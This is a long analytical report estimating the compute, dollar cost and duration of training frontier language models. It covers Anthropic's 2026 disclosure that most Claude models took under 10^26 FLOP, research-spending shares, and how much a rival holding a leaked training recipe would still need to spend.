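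A utilization figure has to be used with the peak speed it was calculated from. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion FLOP per second as the H800's FP8 peak, below the 1,979 trillion that Nvidia lists for the H100. With that peak, DeepSeek's utilization was 23 percent. The percentage for the same run changes with the peak used, so an estimator who takes the percentage from one source and the peak from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

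### The price of a run of 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 2.6 times as much compute as Llama's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above that level. On H100s in BF16, at 40 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, such a run takes 70 million GPU-hours and costs $140 million. Other reasonable assumptions make the cost much higher or lower.

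| Number format and utilization | GPU-hours (millions) | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 50% | 56 | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |
| BF16, 40% | 70 | $105 million | $140 million | $211 million |
| BF16, 30% | 94 | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
| BF16, 15% | 187 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| FP8, 40% | 35 | $53 million | $70 million | $105 million |
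| FP8, 17% (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 81 | $122 million | $162 million | $243 million |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, but they are not equally likely. Meta and DeepSeek, with very different models and chips, both reached the equivalent of about 35 percent utilization in BF16. At that rate the run takes 80 million GPU-hours and costs $120 million to $240 million, depending on the hourly price. The cheapest entry assumes that FP8 delivers its full theoretical speed-up, which DeepSeek didn't get. The most expensive one assumes that the team uses its cluster badly, as a team training its first large model might well do.

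These prices assume that nearly all the work is pretraining. RL costs more per FLOP because the model generates answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for RL in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 5 percent, an RL stage of 10^25 FLOP would take 56 million H100-hours. This stage would add a tenth to the FLOP count of the 10^26 run and about 80 percent to its cost. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in cost, and a rival copying a recipe with a heavy RL stage would need to know how efficiently the original developer ran it.

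Newer chips reduce the number of GPU-hours more than the cost. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, finds that each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much to buy and install as an H100. If the newer chip is a little more than twice as fast and runs at the same utilization, the hardware cost per FLOP falls by perhaps a fifth.

### Rent, amortized cost and purchase price

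The $140 million is the price of renting the chips for the hours of the run, at an hourly rate that includes the owner's electricity, building, staff and profit. Such prices are often hypothetical. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so it may not have paid anyone the $5.576 million rental price. A rival might also be unable to rent tens of thousands of connected chips from a cloud company for just a few months at the usual rate.

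A developer that owns its cluster can calculate an amortized cost by spreading the purchase price over the hardware's useful life and charging each run for the hours it uses. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 upfront for an eight-chip H100 server, including networking and storage, or about $31,000 per chip. If the chips last four years and are never idle, each chip-hour costs 89 cents, and the run's 70 million chip-hours cost $63 million. By Epoch AI's method, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run uses roughly 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $8 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware and electricity together cost about half as much as renting. If the cluster is idle half the time, however, the hardware cost per useful hour doubles and most of the saving disappears.

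The purchase price of the cluster is much higher than either figure, and it depends on the deadline. To finish 70 million GPU-hours in 90 days, a rival would need about 32,500 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion at SemiAnalysis's price. Finishing in 45 days would take at least twice as many chips and cost at least $2 billion. The rental price would be the same in both cases, as long as utilization didn't fall.

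Published figures often leave unclear which kind of cost they cover, and the differences between kinds are large. At H100 prices, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost about $64 million to buy, more than ten times the rental figure for the V3 run. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that, if trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would involve a $200 billion investment. That amount is the purchase price of the chips, servers, switches and cables, not the cost of the run alone.

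To follow a stolen recipe, a rival that already has a suitable cluster mainly has to pay for electricity and give up other work its chips could be doing. A rival that can rent a cluster needs about $140 million for a run of this size. If it has no cluster and can't rent one, it has to spend about $1 billion on one before it can start, although it would still own the chips afterwards.

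## How much compute recent frontier models took

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how much compute Anthropic used to train its Claude models, and they mostly guessed too high. On 4 December, the company gave an upper limit for most of that year's models. A rival with the recipe for one of these models would need much less compute to retrain it than the published estimates implied. This may not be true of the largest models, which a rival would probably want most.

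### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure came from Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founders who also co-wrote the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

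McCandlish added on social media that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Outsiders can learn little else from the statement. Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. It also didn't say which new methods it had used or how much compute each had saved, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

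McCandlish's statement is only about "most" models, so Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP without making the statement false. Claude models come in several sizes, with Haiku the smallest, then Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and a company that releases many small models can easily keep most of its models under a limit. The statement does cover "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", but a model that did so early in the year could have fallen well behind by November.

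The limit seems to include reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that a follow-up on social media confirmed this. But the limit applies to a single training run, so it presumably excludes experiments and generating synthetic text. Generating that text can take substantial compute. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^24 FLOP to write ten trillion tokens, at two FLOP per parameter per token.

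Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but it is unlikely to have invented a low figure to argue for more regulation of itself. It wants lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). The proposal also suggests that some Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because otherwise the lower threshold would not cover any more of them.

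### Earlier estimates from outside

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 40 times Anthropic's limit. Assuming that every leading developer was on this trend would have badly overestimated the compute needed to retrain most Claude models.

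The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on public statements by xAI, which it describes as often vague. Epoch's estimate of the run's carbon emissions allows a rough check. Emitting 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide at 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour would take about 314 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is about 225 million GPU-hours if each H100 drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. To reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to average more than 60 percent of its BF16 peak, far above the roughly 35 percent that Meta and DeepSeek achieved. At 35 percent, the total would be 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Training in FP8 could explain some of the difference, but the true total could easily be nearer 3 × 10^26 than 5 × 10^26.

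Earlier evidence suggested that the best model need not be the one with the most compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had focused on post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a smaller model. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI trained heavily to reason, but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

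Anthropic had also corrected an estimate before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer who reported hearing from the company that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35 percent utilization, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.2 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic said then that future models would be much bigger. Most of those released in 2026 still took less than 10^26 FLOP, though some may be much bigger.

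### How the Claude estimates went wrong

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the size and cost of closed models, had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov revised the guess after the disclosure, in the thread that backslashN had started. Such estimates depend heavily on quantities that outsiders can't see.

One way to estimate a closed model's size is to start from the price of using it. Subtracting the developer's profit margin gives a rough cost of the chips' time. The estimator then assumes what fraction of the chips' maximum speed, in arithmetic or in reading memory, the developer achieves when serving customers. The cost and the assumed speed give the work done per token, and so the number of active parameters. If the chips run less efficiently than assumed, the same price pays for less work, so the model must be smaller than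 estimated.

The number of training tokens needs another assumption, usually that the developer chose the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. If that ratio is r, then D = rN, and the formula for training compute becomes

C = 6rN²

When the amount of training data is estimated from a model's size using a fixed ratio, an error in the size affects the compute estimate twice. Overestimating the size by 40 percent roughly doubles the compute estimate, even if the ratio is right.

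Nesov also had an estimate of the cluster, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. In three months, at 40 percent of their FP8 peak, that many chips would do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The model's assumed size and token ratio give nearly the same total. The agreement looks reassuring, but it shows only that the guesses fitted together. Nesov's revised set fits together just as well:

| Assumption about the Opus 4 series | Before the disclosure | After |
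|---|---|---|
| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Share of chip speed achieved in serving | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens (computed) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (computed) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

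The number format matters only for the estimate from hardware, where assuming FP8 doubled the total that Nesov attributed to the cluster.

Anthropic's statement can't confirm the new numbers individually, because a model with 325 billion active parameters and the old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter would also take about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov considered a model half the original size but thought it would mean the chips reached only about 30 percent of their speed in serving, which is probably why the final guess is between the two sizes.

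Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Opus 5.0 possibly did too. The Fable models may well have taken more, and Opus 5.5 probably did. Fable and Mythos are closely related models at the top of Anthropic's range. Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied.

Several of these models may also share a base. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining their existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心), gives loss figures compatible with this. Anthropic's loss was 0.250 for Fable 5 in June, 0.248 for Fable 5.1 in August and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If Nesov is right, a rival starting without weights would need compute for the original training and every continuation, so counting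 only the latest run would give too low a total.

### Developers who publish their numbers

Compute estimates for open-weight models are much less uncertain because several developers publish both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Others give enough detail about their hardware for a rougher calculation.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
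|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 2025 | 32 billion | computed from hardware | at most 2 × 10^24 | 1.4 million H100 (reported) |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | 225 million H100 (from emissions) |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 2026 | 23 billion | 17 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 million H100 (computed) |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | computed from hardware | computed from hardware | about 2 × 10^24 | 860,000 B200 (planned) |
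| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 million H100 (computed) |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | under 10^26 | under 80 million H100 (computed) |

The computed GPU-hours assume H100s running at 35 percent of their BF16 peak, whatever hardware the developer used. The K2-Horizon total covers the main pretraining stage and its continuation on longer documents. For K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra compute for attention, so the real totals are somewhat higher. The Olmo 3 figure is an upper limit because it assumes the cluster ran at its reported 41 percent utilization for the whole 56 days.

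DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but less than a tenth of Anthropic's limit. That shortfall seems to come more from the size of the model than from the amount of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than the 27 trillion implied by Nesov's new guess for the Opus 4 series, but it used about a ninth as many parameters for each token.

None of these open-weight models matches Anthropic's best, so their totals are better treated as a lower bound on the compute a frontier model takes. The totals also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic training text, such as the K2 team's.

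### How much goes to reinforcement learning

For DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, the stages that followed both pretraining and the extension to longer documents took only about 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours. Olmo 3's later stages took about a sixth of its calendar time and probably a smaller share of its FLOP.

Companies that concentrate on reasoning and coding use much more compute for post-training. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, after it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from the previous version. Composer is a specialised model, and a high ratio of post-training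 to pretraining compute is easier to reach with a small base model, so the example shows that such a ratio is possible but is limited evidence about a general model like Fable.

Anthropic has not published how it splits compute between pretraining and later stages. Kaplan's data show how much the later stages can contribute to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A rival that copied only Sonnet 3.7's pretraining would have missed whatever produced that gain.

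Reinforcement learning's share of total FLOP can be much smaller than its share of chip time, because it uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If the two stages ran on the same chips for the same length of time, and reinforcement learning was half as efficient, it would account for a third of the total FLOP. At a quarter of the efficiency, it would account for a fifth.

Low utilization during reinforcement learning could add greatly to a rival's costs. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP, a third of it in reinforcement learning. Pretraining at 35 percent utilization would need about 54 million H100-hours, and reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization would need another 94 million. At $2 an hour, the total would be nearly $300 million, compared with $160 million if the whole run were pretraining. Anthropic's limit on FLOP therefore doesn't put an equally firm limit on GPU-hours.

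### A target for the end of 2026

A reasonable range for training a model as capable as the best public ones is 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with 10^26 as a working figure. At pretraining efficiency, that takes 24 million to 400 million H100-hours, which would cost $48 million to $800 million to rent. A large reinforcement learning stage could roughly double the cost at any point in the range.

The lower end assumes that Anthropic's remark about models taking far less than 10^26 FLOP applies to some models near the top of its lineup. This lower figure is about three times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total and less than half of Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series. The upper end is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. It is also high enough to include Fable 5.2 if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic then trained it further.

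Nesov estimates that techniques that became available in 2026, after Fable 5.0 was pretrained, cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. On that estimate, a developer that knew them could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP, though matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A rival that stole an up-to-date recipe would need only this smaller amount, while one with only the original recipe for Fable 5.0 would have to repeat the original 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

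The compute used to train frontier models need not grow as fast as the old trend suggests. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Developers may still choose to use more. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the working figure for 2026. Before the disclosure, Nesov had expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

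## What a rival with the recipe does not have to spend

At the working figure of 10^26 FLOP, renting chips for the final training run costs about $160 million, or nearly $300 million if a third of the compute goes to reinforcement learning (RL). The original developer spent much more than this before it knew what to run. It tested ideas at small scale, generated synthetic data and trained models that it never released. A rival with the recipe can skip most of that work. The recipe may also include better methods than the rival's own, in which case the rival's final run needs less compute.

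### The final run as a share of research spending

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to final training runs. Their figure for OpenAI comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of its released models. The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese and disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

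For these two, Denain and Wu took each released model's training FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or used a range of plausible values where the developer had published too little, and converted the FLOP to dollars. A company pays for research some months before a release, so they compared twelve months of spending with the models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing the utilization, chip price and any missing FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges.

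| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of money. The final run's share of the FLOP is larger because experiments use chips less efficiently, leaving them idle between jobs and while engineers fix bugs. If experiments were half as efficient as the final run, a final run that took 10 percent of the money would account for 18 percent of the FLOP.

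The differences between the shares may mean little, because they cover only three companies and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This estimate is somewhat too low, because the R&D total still includes video research.

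The period covered is also uncertain. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives almost the same amount for MiniMax, $142 million, but for only the first nine months of 2025. If the nine-month period is right and spending was steady, the share including Hailuo was closer to 17 percent.

Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL utilization, which adds to the uncertainty. The same amount of RL costs two to five times as much under the lower range, which could noticeably raise the share for a company that did a lot of RL.

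The $5.6 million that DeepSeek's technical report gives for V3 excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. DeepSeek gives no cost for this work. As a rough comparison, its cluster of 2,048 chips provides about 18 million GPU-hours a year, and V3 took 2.8 million, or 16 percent. DeepSeek also had other servers, so if it used them for research too, the final run was a smaller share of its R&D compute.

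### Why companies that lag should spend less on research

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Z.ai probably fits even less well than this suggests, because its R&D figure covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. Adding the cost of its own hardware would reduce the share for final runs.

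Denain and Wu don't have a firm explanation. Z.ai may have been trying to develop its own methods, which takes experiments no matter how much a company copies from others. It may also have learned less from the leaders than the theory assumes. A company can learn from rumours and published papers that a method works without learning which settings to use.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence that borrowed ideas don't remove the need for experiments. But their spending is a better guide to what a rival would spend without a recipe than with one, because both companies had to work from public information, staff who changed jobs and the outputs of other companies' models. A written recipe would contain many of the results that their experiments were meant to find.

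### What Anthropic's filing adds

The most recent evidence on a frontier company's R&D spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI attributes to all of 2025 based on press reports.

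A final run costing $160 million would be less than 4 percent of that half-year's R&D compute. A run with a large RL stage would cost nearly $300 million, or less than 7 percent. Even a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the top of the plausible range, would be at most 18 percent if nearly all of it were pretraining. These percentages are rough because Anthropic probably doesn't pay the assumed $2 per H100-hour. Anthropic also trains several models in six months, so its final runs together take a larger share, but a rival that wants only one of those models has to repeat only one run.

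Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track compute allocation, and gave some figures for the company's own R&D compute. From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of it and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates final runs from experiments. A rival that cared only about capability could presumably skip much of the safety work, but that would save little compute.

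Research budgets are growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most Claude models released in 2026 still took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Unless the largest models account for most of the new spending, the final training run is becoming a smaller share of the cost of developing a model.

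New methods also take more compute to discover than they used to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

A recipe also saves wages. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Z.ai spent about 39 cents in the first half of the year. Some of those employees did no research, and a rival would still need engineers to carry out the recipe.

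### What better methods save on the run itself

Without the recipe, a rival with older methods needs more compute to reach the same capability. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year and the rival is *t* years behind, it needs *g*^*t* times as much.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that compute needs have historically halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

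Suppose the original developer used 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $160 million. A rival using older methods would have to pay:

| Yearly gain | Six months behind | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | $270 million | $450 million | $1.3 billion |
| 6-fold | $390 million | $960 million | $5.8 billion |
| 10-fold (rumoured) | $510 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |

For a rival one year behind, the recipe would therefore save about $290 million at the historical rate and $800 million at the newer one. The real saving is probably smaller, because published papers already describe some of the methods. If public information cut the rival's effective lag to six months, the saving would fall to between $110 million and $230 million.

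The saving also depends on the size of the rival's run, because some methods help large models more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then uses newer methods to train another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. A rival that uses the recipe to train a smaller model may therefore save less than one that retrains the model at full size.

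Progress may have sped up since these rates were measured. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods can lower the loss, so this isn't a sevenfold increase in algorithmic progress.

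METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to isolating the effect of methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. These figures describe scores on well-defined tasks, so they can't be put into the formula either. But they suggest that the historical rate of 2.8 is now too low for Anthropic, and that an up-to-date recipe is worth more than that row of the table implies.

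A recipe might not make up for a large shortage of chips. Suppose a rival is a year behind and has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the recipe made its training six times as efficient, it would still need about 1.7 times its current compute to match the leader's model in the same time. If the efficiency gain matched the historical rate, it would need 3.5 times its current compute. Epoch AI also doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap, partly because leaders copy laggards too. This objection is weaker for a secret leak, which helps only one side. Epoch AI's other argument is that a copier still needs perhaps three months for a new training run while the leader moves ahead, and this applies to any rival without the weights.

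These savings shouldn't be added to the research costs the rival avoids, because without the recipe it could either pay for experiments to find the better methods or keep its old methods and pay for a larger run. A rival that is one year behind and wants a single model would probably find the larger run cheaper, since the extra $290 million to $800 million is far less than a frontier developer spends on research in a year. For a rival two years behind, with sixfold yearly gains, the extra compute would cost $5.6 billion, and research would start to look like better value. Research would also benefit later models. Some old methods might never reach the same capability, however much compute the rival used.

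### What the rival still has to pay for

A rival would be reckless to start a $160 million run without testing the recipe first. It would train small models to check that its data and software gave the expected results. If not, it would have to find out whether the fault lay in the recipe, its copy of the data or its code. It would also have to adapt the recipe to its own chips and software, and the large run might use those chips less efficiently than the original developer used its own.

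A rival will waste some of the compute in its large run. Even Meta's experienced team lost up to a tenth of its cluster's time to failures, restarts and maintenance. The rival could also discover a mistake weeks into training and have to start again.

The rival also has to generate any synthetic text again. In the earlier example, generating ten trillion tokens takes roughly 10^24 FLOP, or 1 percent of the final run's FLOP. At 5 percent utilization, that costs about $11 million, much more than 1 percent of the final run's cost.

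Developers publish little about the time and compute that failed starts and porting take, so any total depends on assumptions. The table compares a team that has trained several large models with one training its first. The assumptions for the experienced team are 35 percent utilization, tests that use 5 percent as much compute as the final run, and failures that waste another 10 percent. For the new team, they are 25 percent utilization, tests that use 15 percent, and failed starts that waste half as much compute as a full run.

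| Cost | Experienced team | First large model |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of 10^26 FLOP | $160 million | $225 million |
| Small test runs | $8 million | $34 million |
| Failed starts and lost work | $16 million | $112 million |
| Synthetic text | $11 million | $11 million |
| Total | $195 million | $382 million |

The experienced team pays about 1.2 times the cost of the original run, and the new team about 2.4 times.

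### Does the rival pay only a tenth?

Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learned what works could match a frontier developer's results "for a fraction of the original cost". Going by their OpenAI figure, that fraction would be a tenth. If the original run took a tenth of the developer's R&D compute spending, the experienced team would pay about 12 percent of that spending and the new team about 24 percent. If it took 22.6 percent, as at MiniMax, the new team would pay more than half.

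For one of Anthropic's models, the fraction could be much lower. A $160 million run is less than 4 percent of the company's R&D compute spending for the first half of 2026, so the experienced team would pay less than 5 percent of that spending and the new team less than 9 percent. But much of Anthropic's research in those months was probably for later models, and the recipe also drew on research from earlier years. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its spending went into a particular recipe.

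A tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate for an experienced rival copying one model from a developer with a large research budget. It is too low for a team that has never trained a model of this size, or for a recipe from a developer that did little research of its own. The estimate also covers only the compute used, so a rival that has to buy a cluster for the run needs far more money upfront.

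## How long a training run takes and what limits its speed

Pretraining with 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s. Adding chips shortens this only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to speed up than pretraining, and it may take most of the training time for a model with a large RL stage.

### From chips to days

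For a given amount of training compute C, the duration depends on the speed of the cluster:

days = C ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × 86,400)

At 40 percent of their peak BF16 speed, 100,000 H100s do 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast.

| Training compute | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 Blackwell chips |
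|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 146 days | 29 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 731 days | 146 days | 58 days |

The first row is the working figure for a model as capable as the best public ones, and the second is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Every run in the table would take about 14 percent longer at the 35 percent utilization that Meta and DeepSeek achieved.

A rival with 20,000 H100s could do the smaller run in five months but would need two years for the larger one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The formula gives two days for 10^26 FLOP on that many chips. This is probably too short, because the formula assumes the same utilization for any number of chips.

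### Published run lengths

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 come to 54 days of pretraining on its 2,048 chips. Meta's reported GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B come to 78 days on 16,384 H100s, but the run probably took longer because Meta used only half as many chips for part of it.

A more recent example is Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took 33 days on 2,048 B300s, a late Blackwell chip. The company could afford the machines for just over 30 days and designed the model partly to fit that limit.

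| Model | Chips | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 54 days (from GPU-hours) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 H100s | at least 78 days (from GPU-hours) |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 47 days |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200s | about 70 days (planned) |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 33 days |

The largest of these clusters had 32 times as many chips as the smallest, yet all the runs took between one and three months. Developers seem to decide roughly how long they are willing to train and then choose a model their chips can train in that time. A rival with a much larger cluster than the original developer's could therefore repeat a run much faster.

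Trinity Large also shows that the formula can underestimate training time. The run took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,048 B300s would finish in about a week at 40 percent utilization. It actually took 33 days, which implies utilization of about 9 percent. This is probably partly because the model sends each token through only four of 256 sub-networks, so each sub-network gets few tokens at a time and the chips spend more of their time moving weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses a larger share of its sub-networks and reached 35 percent. For a very sparse model, a rival would do better to use the utilization from the recipe if it can, because the usual assumption could be wrong by a factor of four.

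Newer hardware makes a large difference. Arcee estimated that the same run would have taken two to three months on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. By that estimate, the newer chips were roughly two to three times as fast, about what the chips' specifications suggest.

### Why runs longer than nine months stop paying

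In 2025, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest by compute at release. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months waste money, and that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027.

The reasoning goes back to Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date and can choose when to start. An early start gives more days of training. A late start gives better chips and better methods. If progress multiplies the value of a day's training by e^g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

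L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With hardware progress alone, Epoch AI originally put g at 0.281, so the best length was about three and a half years. The 2025 calculation used a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain in chip performance per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and L is 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, the range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

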